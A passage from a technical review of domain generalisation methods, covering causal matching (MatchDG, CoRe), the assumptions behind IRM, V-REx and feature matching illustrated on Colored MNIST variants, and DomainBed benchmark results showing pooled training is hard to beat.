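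$$x_c = g_c(o), \qquad x_a = g_a(d, o, \varepsilon_a), \qquad x = g_x(x_c, x_a, \varepsilon_x), \qquad y = h(x_c, \varepsilon_y).$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. A change of domain is an intervention on $x_a$, so an X-ray of the same patient at another hospital looks different but shows the same lungs. A separate variable for the object's true class influences what the object is like. The model therefore covers both images caused by a disease and labels that a person chooses by looking at the image.

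Since $x_c$ depends only on the object, it is independent of the domain once we know the object, written $x_c \perp D \mid O$. It can still depend on the domain if we know only the class. For example, if one hospital treats children and another treats the elderly, the lungs of their pneumonia patients differ. In general, the causal features therefore satisfy neither overall matching nor class-conditional matching, even with unlimited data.

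The condition they do satisfy is that inputs from the same object have the same features in every domain. Perfect matching turns this into a penalty:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w\circ\phi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(j,k)} \text{dist}\big(\phi(x_j),\, \phi(x_k)\big).$$

The second sum runs over pairs of inputs that show the same object in different domains. The classification loss rules out the trivial solution of mapping every input to the same point.

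Suppose we send one patient's blood to both training labs in the earlier example. The reading $x_1$ rises by 1 from the first lab to the second, but $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. Any linear feature $ax_1 + bx_2$ changes by $a + b$, so one patient is enough to show that an invariant feature needs $b = -a$. If we instead pair random patients with the same label, the average squared distance within pairs is 0.67 for $x_1$ and 1.67 for $x_1 - x_2$, so the penalty is smaller for $x_1$, the wrong feature.

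### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that the true matches are available and that there is a fixed number of training domains, each with unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the causal features have zero penalty, and for some penalty weight, a classifier that minimises the objective predicts $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_c]$, the best possible prediction from the causal features.

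This second claim also requires $x_a$ to keep some randomness even when the object and the domain are fixed. For example, two X-rays of one patient at one hospital might differ slightly in brightness. If $\phi$ depended on $x_a$, two images of the same object would sometimes have different features, and the penalty would not be zero. So $\phi$ can depend only on $x_c$, and the classification loss selects the most accurate predictor of that kind. That predictor is the same in every domain because the label depends on the domain only through $x_c$.

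Without this randomness, the guarantee fails. The laboratory example shows why, since each instrument adds exactly the same error every time. The feature

$$x_1 - x_2 + (x_2-1)(x_2-2)$$

equals the true level in both training labs, where the last term is zero, so it has no penalty and allows perfect training accuracy. In the test lab, the last term adds 2 to every level, and the model gives every patient label 1. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for images that each domain rotates by a fixed angle, because a network could memorise how to undo each training angle without learning to handle others. They conjecture that limits on model size prevent this in practice, since one rule for all angles may be simpler than a separate rule for each.

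They also prove that the causal features cannot be uniquely identified, even if we know the objects and can intervene on the domain. In their example, $y = o$ and $x = o + o\,d$. The causal feature could be $o$, $2o$ or any other invertible function of $o$, because the later mechanisms can undo the change. The ambiguity does not harm prediction here, since all these versions carry the same information about the label.

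Even a model that uses only causal features needs to have seen the relevant ones, so *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* adds the condition that every causal feature in the test domain must also occur in training. For example, a model trained only on adults won't learn from matching how pneumonia looks in a baby, even if it learns to ignore the scanner.

### When the objects are known

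Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, had already used objects to find stable features, but within a single dataset and without domain labels. Their method, CoRe, needs to know that certain images show the same person or thing. It groups images that share both the object and the label, and penalises the average variance of the predictions within a group:

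$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\mathrm{Var}_g\big(f(x)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups and $\mathrm{Var}_g$ is the average squared difference between a prediction in group $g$ and the group's mean prediction. An image without a known partner forms its own group and adds nothing to the penalty. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen studied logistic regression on images that depend linearly on the spurious features. They proved that the loss of pooled training is unbounded when those features can shift arbitrarily far. With enough grouped images and a very large penalty weight, CoRe approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any logistic regression model can have in this setting.

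One experiment tested how well classifiers detect glasses in photographs of celebrities. The researchers lowered the image quality of the training photographs that showed glasses, by an amount barely visible to people. Pooled training had an error of 2% on similar test images and 65% when the photographs without glasses had the lower quality instead. CoRe, with 5,000 grouped images among 20,000, had errors of 13% and 28%. It was much more accurate after the shift but somewhat less accurate where image quality was still a useful clue.

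Another of their experiments compared grouping images by object, here a person, with grouping them by class. The task was to tell men from women when most men in the training data wore glasses and most women did not. The shifted test set reversed this pattern. Grouping 500 of the 16,982 images by person lowered the error on that set from 38.5% to 24.1%. Grouping all the images by class alone did not improve on pooled training.

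If no two images show the same object, a developer can create pairs by altering an image in ways that should not affect its label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did this in the glasses experiment by pairing photographs with copies of different image quality. CoRe did better with these pairs than with pairs of different photographs, because only the quality varied within a pair. Adding the copies to pooled training made no noticeable difference, since quality still predicted the label.

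Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, supplied a theory for such alterations. If a developer knows every transformation that leaves the causal features unchanged, they can use data from one domain to find a model with the lowest worst-case risk over all domains that share the causal mechanism. They don't have to identify the causal features, and a suitable subset of the transformations is enough. It is difficult to know which transformations qualify. Wang and colleagues give rotation as an example for handwritten digits, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

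### How MatchDG looks for matches

Most datasets do not record which images share an object, so Mahajan and colleagues designed MatchDG, which first estimates the matches and then trains the classifier.

1. For each class, take the domain with the most examples of that class. Pair each of these examples with a random example of the same class from every other domain.
2. Train a network to give paired inputs similar features and inputs of different classes dissimilar ones.
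3. Every few epochs, replace the pairs. Each example's new partner in another domain is the example of the same class whose features are closest to its own. Return to step 2 and repeat until training converges.
4. Compute the final pairs from the learned features. Then train a new network from scratch with the perfect-matching objective, using these pairs in place of the true ones.

Step 2 uses a *contrastive loss*. For a pair $(j,k)$ it is

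$$\ell(j,k) = -\log\frac{e^{s(j,k)/\tau}}{e^{s(j,k)/\tau} + \sum_{i:\,y_i\ne y_j} e^{s(j,i)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the features, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the sum covers the examples of other classes in the batch. The number $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The experiments set it to 0.05. With one example of another class in the batch, a pair with similarity 0.9 has a loss of 0.69 if the other example is equally similar, and 0.13 if its similarity is 0.8.

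The denominator excludes other examples of the same class, so the loss does not push them away. Different kinds of the same class can therefore have different features. Earlier methods combined a contrastive loss with classification in a single stage. Mahajan and colleagues separated the two so that the classification loss would not interfere with the search for matches, and found more true matches this way.

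Several examples may have the same nearest neighbour, which leaves others without a partner. The final training stage therefore adds randomly chosen examples to each batch and applies only the classification loss to them.

A hybrid version, MDGHybrid, adds another penalty to step 4. Besides the estimated matches between domains, it uses known matches, which pair each image with an altered copy, such as a cropped or flipped one.

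### Does the assumption behind MatchDG hold?

MatchDG assumes that the causal features of two inputs from the same class are closer to each other than to those of any input from another class. This assumption is hard to satisfy for medical images, where mild pneumonia may look more like a healthy lung than like severe pneumonia.

Both of the paper's counter-examples violate it. In the laboratory example, patients with levels of 0.1 and −0.1 have different labels, while two positive patients at different labs can be almost 3 units apart. In the slab data, neighbouring slabs always have opposite labels, so each example is closer to the other class than to the next slab of its own class. Perfect matching worked there because it used the slab numbers.

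Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory example breaks the assumption and offer a variation that satisfies it. They shift every true level away from zero by more than 1.5 and increase the instrument errors by the same amount. With a shift of 2, training patients with the same label are at most 3 units apart and those with different labels are at least 4 apart. Class-conditional matching still cannot recover the true level.

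However, MatchDG could fail on this variation too. The instruments now add 3 to the true level at the first lab and 4 at the second, and the reading $x_1$ still has the same distribution within each class at both labs. If the network relies on $x_1$, it will match a patient with a true level of 4 at the first lab to a patient with a true level of 3 at the second, since both readings are 7. The true levels in such pairs differ by 1, so choosing new pairs would only reinforce the network's reliance on $x_1$. The assumption doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the gap between classes, and MatchDG has to match inputs within a class.

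*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) proposes a method that requires neither a matching function nor several domains. It uses part of the network to extract spurious features, then matches training examples according to how those features classify them.

### Rotated digits and clothing

Mahajan and colleagues tested MatchDG on rotated digits from MNIST and rotated pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with each angle as a domain. The same base image appears at every training angle, so the correct matches are known, but MatchDG has no access to them. The table shows accuracy at 0° and 90°, the hardest angles, averaged over three runs.

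| Data and training angles | Pooled training | IRM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 15° to 75° (five) | 93.0% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Digits, 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 75.7% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| Digits, 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Clothing, 15° to 75° (five) | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing, 30°, 45°, 60° | 36.1% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 54.0% |
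| Clothing, 30°, 45° | 26.1% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |

MatchDG beat pooled training in every row, and by more when there were fewer training angles. Using the true matches did better still, by about 9 to 11 points with two angles. The matching penalty stays active after the network fits every training label, whereas pooled training alone can by then bring IRM's penalty close to zero.

With five training angles, 28.9% of MatchDG's digit pairs and 17.9% of its clothing pairs were true matches. Matching on features from pooled training gave 15.8% and 2.1%. The true match was among the ten nearest candidates for 64.2% of digits and 43.1% of clothing items, although the paper's abstract gives over 50% for both. When the pairs were not updated during training, only 12.3% of digit pairs and 7.7% of clothing pairs were true matches.

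Exact matches may not be essential. In a separate test on digits, Mahajan and colleagues mixed true matches with random same-class pairs. Accuracy rose from 93.4% with no true matches to 94.7% when 75% of the matches were true and 96.0% when all were. MatchDG reached 95.1% with fewer than a third of its matches correct, and the pattern for clothing was similar. MatchDG's wrong matches must therefore be much more useful than random ones, presumably because they pair digits of similar shape.

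The advantage depends on the set-up. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use all 70,000 digits and hold out one of six angles at a time, so most test angles lie between two training angles. There, MatchDG averaged 97.6% accuracy and pooled training averaged 98.0%. Mahajan and colleagues think a larger network for the matching stage would have helped.

### Photographs, drawings and X-rays

PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes, drawn from four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). It has no known matches across domains, so MatchDG can only look for similar images. With the ResNet-18 image network, average accuracy over the four test domains was 81.7% for pooled training, 81.9% for random same-class pairs, 83.2% for MatchDG and 84.4% for the hybrid. With the larger ResNet-50, it was 85.7% for pooled training, 86.1% for MatchDG and 87.5% for the hybrid.

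The best earlier method, RSC, scored slightly higher than the hybrid with both networks. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most. With AlexNet, an older network, the hybrid scored 70.5% and RSC 76.1%. Mahajan and colleagues took the scores of earlier methods from other papers, some of which do not report how settings were chosen. The method of choosing matters because using labelled test data to choose the hybrid's settings raised its ResNet-18 score from 84.4% to 85.5%, about as much as the hybrid had gained over MatchDG.

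The kind of altered copy matters too. For PACS, the copies were made by cropping, flipping, changing colours and converting to greyscale. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* describes work in which pairs made by cropping, scaling and flipping did little for accuracy in new domains, but a few hundred pairs with replaced backgrounds improved it significantly. Pairs help only if they vary the features that change between domains, and flipping does not change the style that distinguishes a photograph from a sketch.

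The hardest test was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three sources, RSNA, CheXpert and NIH. Mahajan and colleagues added a spurious feature to the training domains by shifting all the healthy images down, by a different distance for each source. They did not shift the test images. Half the images in each source showed pneumonia, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the test source itself.

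| Test source | Pooled training | IRM | MatchDG | Hybrid | Trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 55.1% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 64.3% | 73.8% |
| CheXpert | 60.9% | 63.3% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| NIH | 53.4% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 57.6% | 59.9% |

The hybrid was the best method on RSNA and NIH, while MatchDG alone beat pooled training only on RSNA. The estimated matches therefore contributed little on two of the three sources, and most of the gain came from the altered copies. One likely reason is that random cropping changes where the lungs appear in the frame, which is the spurious feature in this test. On CheXpert, the hybrid did no better than pooled training and trailed IRM by 2.7 points. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the variety of images within the training sources may explain the mixed results, but they did not test this.

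## What the approaches assume, compared on one example

Each approach requires some quantity to be equal across the training domains, with the intention that stable features meet this requirement and spurious features violate it. Whether they do depends on how the data shift between domains.

| Approach | Quantity held equal across domains | What must be true of the data | Shifts covered | Shifts that break it | Information needed beyond domain labels |
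|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal feature matching | Distribution of the features, $P(\phi(X))$ | Stable features are equally common in every domain | Changes in appearance only | Different label shares, or a different mix of cases | None |
| Class-conditional matching | Distribution of the features within each class, $P(\phi(X)\mid Y)$ | Stable features are equally common within each class | Changes in appearance, label shift | A different mix of cases within a class, or a different rate of wrong labels | Class labels |
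| IRM | Average label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\phi(X)]$ | Stable features imply the same average label everywhere | Changes in spurious relations, in how common the features are and, in regression, in the noise level | Label shift when the features are imperfect, or a different rate of wrong labels | Labels |
| V-REx | Risk of the model, $R_e(f)$ | The right model has the same risk everywhere | Changes in spurious relations, and in the mix of inputs if all are equally hard | Domains that differ in noise or difficulty | Labels |
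| Causal matching | Features of inputs that show the same object | An object's causal features do not depend on the domain | Changes in appearance, in the mix of objects and in label noise | Wrong matches, or spurious features that matched inputs share | Which inputs show the same object, or a way to find or create such pairs |

The last column lists only what the penalty uses; all five approaches also need labels to train the classifier. The entries describe the exact conditions with unlimited data. A finite penalty weight enforces these conditions only in part.

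### The original Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, half the images are red and half the digits are high in both training domains. Marginal matching therefore doesn't penalise a feature map that keeps only colour or only shape. It does penalise one that keeps both, because 65% of high digits are red in the first domain and 70% in the second. But a network can remove this penalty by dropping shape, without losing training accuracy, because the best prediction on the training data depends only on colour.

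Class-conditional matching, IRM and V-REx all reject colour and accept shape. All three compare the same numbers, which are 80% and 90% for colour and 75% in both domains for shape. The numbers are the same because the two labels are equally common, and so are the two colours. By Bayes' rule, the share of red images among those with label 1 then equals the share of label 1 among the red images, and both equal the accuracy of the colour rule. The dataset therefore cannot distinguish between these three conditions.

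Causal matching penalises differences between matched images, so its result depends on how well the images are matched. Suppose the same handwritten digit appears once in each domain, with a new draw for the label flip and the colour. The shape never differs within such a pair, but the colour differs in 44% of pairs, so the penalty falls on colour. If images with the same label are paired at random instead, the penalty falls more on shape. Shape then differs in 37.5% of pairs and colour in only 26%, because colour follows the noisy label more closely than shape does.

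### Changing the share of high digits

A small change to the data shows how the conditions differ. Suppose high digits make up 50% of the first training domain and 70% of the second. The label noise stays at 25%, and colour still agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first domain and 90% in the second. In the second domain, the share of images with label 1 is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. Of these images, 0.525/0.6 = 87.5% show a high digit.

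| | Colour, domain 1 | Colour, domain 2 | Shape, domain 1 | Shape, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of red images, or of high digits | 50% | 58% | 50% | 70% |
| The same share among images with label 1 | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87.5% |
| The same share among images with label 0 | 20% | 10% | 25% | 43.75% |
| Share with label 1 among red images, or high digits | 80% | 93.1% | 75% | 75% |
| Share with label 1 among green images, or low digits | 20% | 14.3% | 25% | 25% |
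| Error rate when predicting from the feature | 20% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Class-conditional matching now rejects both shape, the right feature, and colour. Colour's shares differ by 10 points in each class, while shape's differ by 12.5 and 18.75 points, so a penalty on these differences favours colour. Marginal matching also favours colour, because the gap is 8 points for colour and 20 for shape. IRM and V-REx still accept shape and reject colour. So does causal matching with true matches, because two images of the same digit have the same shape however common that digit is.

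The change in the share of high digits is a covariate shift in the stable feature. A table in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* lists adversarial feature matching, with and without class labels, as robust to covariate shift, but this example is an exception.

A correct condition does not guarantee successful training. Shape satisfies IRM's condition here, but IRM did worse than V-REx when Krueger and colleagues varied the share of low digits in much the same way.

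### Changing the noise

IRM and V-REx give different results when one domain is noisier than another, as in the river example. A regression version of Colored MNIST shows how this difference in noise affects all five conditions. Let $S$ be +1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one, with equal probability. The target $Y$ is $S$ plus noise with variance 1 in the first training domain and 4 in the second. The spurious feature $C$ is the strength of the colour. It equals $Y$ plus noise with variance 1 in both training domains, but can have any relationship to $Y$ in a test domain.

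The shape rule $\hat Y = S$ has mean squared errors of 1 and 4 in the two domains. Their sum is 5 and their variance is 2.25, so the rule's V-REx objective is $5 + 2.25\beta$. The colour rule $\hat Y = C$ has an error of 1 in both domains, so its objective is 2. V-REx therefore selects colour over shape at every penalty weight $\beta$. IRM instead requires the multiple of a feature that best predicts $Y$ to be the same in both domains. For shape that multiple is 1 in both domains, while for colour it is 0.67 in the first and 0.83 in the second, so IRM keeps shape and rejects colour.

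Class-conditional matching, with the value of $Y$ in place of the class, wrongly keeps $C$ and discards shape, $S$. The distribution of $C$ given $Y$ is the same in both domains, but when $Y = 1$, the chance that the digit is high is 88% in the first domain and 62% in the second. Marginal matching happens to keep shape here, because $S$ has the same distribution in both domains and $C$ does not. Causal matching also keeps shape, because its penalty does not use the labels.

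According to Krueger and colleagues, IRM has an advantage in noisy domains partly because it compares only the average of $Y$ given the features, not the full distribution. This advantage disappears with yes-or-no labels, because the average label is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution. Suppose the original Colored MNIST had 25% wrong labels in the first domain and 35% in the second. A high digit would then have label 1 with probability 75% in the first domain and 65% in the second, and IRM would penalise shape, as would V-REx and class-conditional matching.

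A developer can check a few of these requirements directly. Counting labels shows whether the label shares differ between domains, and a difference is a reason to be wary of marginal matching. Several independent labels for the same image would help show whether one domain has noisier labels. It is harder to check whether a stable feature is equally common within each class, because that requires already knowing the feature.

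### A framework for all five conditions

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* tries to derive all these conditions from one causal model, which resembles Mahajan and colleagues' model without the object. Core factors $X^c$, such as a shape, and non-core factors $X^n$, such as a background, produce the image, but only $X^c$ affects the label. Only the joint distribution of $X^c$ and $X^n$ changes between domains. A model is *causal-invariant* if changing $X^n$ while keeping $X^c$ the same never changes its prediction.

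Causal matching enforces this definition directly on pairs of inputs. For the other approaches, the paper proves that a causal-invariant model or feature map satisfies the relevant condition under extra assumptions. Marginal matching, IRM and V-REx require the distribution of $X^c$ to be the same in every domain. Class-conditional matching requires that the label causes $X^c$ and that the distribution of $X^c$ within each class is the same across domains. The paper describes the conditions as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for causal invariance.

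The conditions are not sufficient, because colour satisfies the marginal condition exactly in the original Colored MNIST. Whether they are necessary depends on the extra assumptions. In the altered version, where the share of high digits changes, the shape rule is still causal-invariant but no longer satisfies the marginal condition, so the penalty pushes the model away from that rule.

The extra assumption is stronger than IRM and V-REx need, since both still accept shape in the altered version. IRM needs it only for feature maps that discard useful information. For example, if a map discards the whole image, the classifier can only predict the average label, which is 50% in the first domain and 60% in the second. If the features keep everything that $X^c$ reveals about the label, values of $X^c$ can become more or less common without harm.

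V-REx can rely on either of two assumptions. The framework assumes that the distribution of $X^c$ is the same in every domain, while Krueger and colleagues assume that the label is equally noisy for every input. They mention the absence of covariate shift as an alternative but find it hard to justify when domains come from interventions on the inputs. If neither assumption holds, V-REx can penalise the correct rule. Suppose 25% of low digits and 10% of high digits have wrong labels in both domains. The shape rule then errs on 17.5% of images in a domain where half the digits are high and 14.5% in one where 70% are, and V-REx penalises this difference. IRM would still keep the shape rule because each shape implies the same label probability in both domains.

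More seriously, Colored MNIST does not fit the framework. The framework assumes that, given the core factors, the rest of the image gives no further information about the label. But in Colored MNIST, the colour is based on the label after the random label flips. In the first domain, a high digit has label 1 with probability 92% if it is red and 43% if it is green. The causal model of Mahajan and colleagues rules this out too, because it assumes the label noise is independent of everything else in the image.

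The framework's main theorem states that a model generalises optimally if it is causal-invariant, has the lowest possible training loss and was trained on data that include all the core factors of the test domain. No model can meet both of the first two requirements in Colored MNIST, because the shape rule misclassifies 25% of the training images and the colour rule 15%. Another theorem in the paper states that pooled training is optimal if every combination of core and non-core factors in the test domain also occurs in training. All four combinations of colour and shape occur in both training domains of Colored MNIST, yet pooled training fails.

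The example would fit the framework if we chose the colour from the digit's shape instead of its final label. If colour agreed with shape 80% and 90% of the time, it would agree with the label only 65% and 70% of the time, and would add no information about the label once the shape was known. Pooled training with enough data would then use shape. The framework therefore fits the cow on the beach, where the trouble comes from limited data or missing combinations, but it does not explain the case for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM, in which a spurious feature carries extra information about the training labels.

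The paper also measures how far a trained model's predictions depend on non-core factors, using an index that equals 1 when there is no dependence. The index was 0.543 for pooled training, 0.541 for RSC, which suppresses a network's strongest features, and 0.662 for a method that penalises large outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. The paper describes both RSC and the output penalty as ways to approach causal invariance, but the measurement supports this only for the output penalty.

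### Shared assumptions

Although the five conditions differ, the approaches have four assumptions in common:

1. The domain labels, or the matched pairs, mark the changes that matter.
2. A stable feature exists that predicts the label well enough, and the model can represent it.
3. The training domains vary the spurious features.
4. The test domain differs from the training domains in the same ways as they differ from each other.

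**Informative domain labels.** If we split the pooled images of Colored MNIST at random, class-conditional matching, IRM and V-REx all allow the model to rely on colour. Even if only a quarter of the images in each domain are assigned to the other, colour agrees with the label 82.5% of the time in one domain and 87.5% in the other. This halves the original gap and cuts the variance of the colour rule's error rates to a quarter, so V-REx needs a penalty weight of 320 instead of 80 for the shape rule to score better. Causal matching is less affected, because true pairs would still differ in colour.

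Training data can confirm this assumption but not refute it. If the relation between a feature and the label clearly differs between domains, the domain labels carry useful information. If no feature shows such a difference, either every feature is stable or the developer has divided the data by the wrong variable. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that robust methods may optimise the wrong thing when the domains are arbitrary partitions unrelated to the shift at deployment.

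The approaches assume that some stable feature predicts the label well enough to be useful, but a stable feature can be nearly worthless. If 45% of the labels in Colored MNIST were wrong, shape would still be stable, but a rule based on it would have an error rate of 45%. Developers can measure how well a candidate feature predicts the label and how much that relation changes across the training domains. But if they find only weak features, they cannot tell whether the model missed a better one.

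The feature also has to be recoverable from the input. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, point out that a feature map shared by all domains assumes that each input has essentially one possible interpretation. They show a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5. In the altered Colored MNIST, if digits within each group are equally common, 5 makes up 10% of the first domain and 14% of the second, while 3 makes up 10% and 6%. If the drawing is equally likely to be either digit when both are equally common, the chance that it is a 5 rises from 50% in the first domain to 70% in the second, and the chance that its label is 1 rises from 50% to 60%. The best prediction therefore changes between domains even though the mechanisms that produce the drawing and the label stay the same.

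Liu and colleagues therefore keep the mechanisms fixed and let the interpretation of an input change with the domain. For a new domain, one version of their method assumes that the object and its background are independent, so a workspace in the background no longer makes a desk more likely. This version replaces the assumption of a shared feature map with an assumption about the test domain.

**Variation in the spurious features.** Suppose every image in Colored MNIST also carried a small mark that agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training domains. If the mark were equally common in both, it would satisfy the marginal, class-conditional, IRM and V-REx conditions. Predicting from the mark would give a 10% error rate, well below the 25% from shape, so all four methods would use it. They would fail in a new domain where the mark was missing or its relation to the label changed.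 Causal matching would exclude the mark only if it differed between images of the same digit.

A developer can test this assumption for suspected features, such as the make of a scanner, by comparing their relation to the label across domains, but cannot test it for features that nobody has thought of. Zhao concludes that "data collection is part of the theorem", because an algorithm can distinguish stable from unstable features only if the training domains contain the right variation.

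Training data cannot establish the assumption that test shifts are of the same kind as the shifts between training domains. Developers often hold out one training domain and treat it as the test domain instead, but this checks only whether the training domains resemble each other. In Colored MNIST, the check would favour a classifier that relies on colour, whichever training domain the developer held out.

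Some test inputs may also lie in a region with no training data. Zhao applies the no-free-lunch argument to this case, and the argument holds under all five conditions because they compare only inputs that occur in training.

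## 2020 onwards: every method under the same conditions

Developers cannot fully check these assumptions in advance, so the case for any method rests largely on its performance in new domains. By 2020 the published scores were hard to compare because research groups used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a software package that trains every method with the same data, network and amount of tuning. The first release compared nine methods on seven image datasets.

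### How DomainBed works

| Dataset | What the model must identify | Domains | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low or high digits | Three levels of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | Ten digits | Six angles from 0° to 75° | 70,000 |
| PACS | 7 classes | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 |
| VLCS | 5 classes | Four existing collections of photographs | 10,729 |
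| Office-Home | 65 classes | Art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | 10 classes of wildlife photographs | Camera traps at four locations | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 345 classes | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 |

DomainBed holds out each domain in turn, trains on the others, measures accuracy on the held-out domain and averages the results. The nine methods are pooled training, group DRO, IRM, four kinds of feature matching (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN), Mixup and MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation). Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Each MLDG step is meant to improve the model on some of the training domains and also on the rest.

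For the five non-digit datasets, every method starts from ResNet-50, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training images are also randomly altered in the same ways for every method. These alterations include crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and, 10% of the time, conversion to greyscale. The two digit datasets use a small network and no alterations.

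Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and test domain. They set aside 20% of the images in every training domain and kept the combination with the highest accuracy on those images. They also tried two other selection rules, which changed some of the rankings. They repeated the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that the error margins would include random variation in the search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

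### The main result

The table shows average accuracy on the test domains, in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 52.0 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 51.9 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
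| MMD | 51.8 | 98.1 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| MLDG | 51.6 | 98.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.2 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 97.9 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | 51.9 | 98.0 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 98.1 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

Only CORAL and Mixup had a higher average than pooled training, by 0.2 and 0.1 points. Some methods beat pooled training by more on single datasets. MMD, for example, gained 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, but its standard error there was 1.4 points. Eight methods on seven datasets give 56 comparisons with pooled training, so a few gaps of this size would appear by chance.

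The averages also hide large differences between test domains. On Colored MNIST, every method scored between 71% and 74% in two test domains and about 10% in the third. In the first two, colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, and the training domains include the one where it agrees only 10% of the time. Colour is right about half the time across the two training domains, so pooled training learns the digit's shape without any penalty term. The third test domain is the original problem, and all nine methods did about as badly there as a rule based on colour.

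IRM and group DRO have low averages mostly because of DomainNet. Without it, pooled training averages 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and group DRO 70.9%. Group DRO may do badly on DomainNet because the six styles differ so much in difficulty, and a method that concentrates on the hardest training domain can neglect what it could learn from the others.

V-REx was not in the first release of DomainBed, but its designers later tested it there on the four datasets that needed the least compute. It scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST, 77.9% on VLCS, 85.8% on PACS and 66.7% on Office-Home. Its average over the four is within 0.1 points of the average for pooled training.

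A tie with pooled training is hard to interpret. DomainBed drew IRM's penalty weight from a range of 0.1 to 100,000. If the search selects a weight near the lower end, where IRM is close to pooled training, the tie is weak evidence of what a strong invariance condition would do.

### Why pooled training did so well

Pooled training in DomainBed also beat the best average that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in the literature on four datasets. It scored 98.0% on Rotated MNIST, where the previous best was 97.2%. On PACS it scored 85.7% (previously 84.5%), on VLCS 77.4% (75.9%) and on Office-Home 67.5% (65.5%). They suspect four reasons:

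- a larger network, since most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18
- strong alterations of the training images
- careful tuning of hyperparameters
- the use of all the digits in Rotated MNIST, where earlier studies had used only 1,000.

They did not test these reasons separately, but other results support the first. In the PACS experiments of Mahajan and colleagues, moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of pooled training by 4 points, more than MatchDG or its hybrid version gained with either network. Older methods also scored much higher on PACS in DomainBed than they had originally, with C-DANN rising from 69.4% to 82.8% and MLDG from 70.0% to 84.8%. A researcher who compared a new method on a large network with those original scores could have mistaken the effect of the network for an effect of the method.

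The second reason, image alteration, means that pooled training in DomainBed already includes some invariances that people chose by hand. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe altering images as a way of removing features. For example, a network that sees the same chair in several colours learns that colour does not identify a chair. These invariances may leave less for a penalty to add.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their result does not refute earlier work, since some of the competing methods might beat pooled training if they used similar techniques. The study does show that new methods should be compared with a strong baseline. The shift in every dataset except Colored MNIST is probably covariate shift, where IRM has no advantage in principle.

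### Gains from weight averaging and better training

Larger gains on DomainBed came from methods that do not compare the training domains. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the network's weights over many consecutive training steps, starting when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling and ending when it begins to rise. The weights at these steps tend to scatter around a region of low loss, and their average lies nearer the middle, where a small change in the weights has little effect on the loss. The idea is that the performance of such a model should also drop less when the data change.

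On the five non-digit datasets, SWAD raised the average accuracy of pooled training from 64.2% to 66.9%. Adding CORAL's feature matching raised it to 67.3%, so most of the improvement came without an invariance condition.

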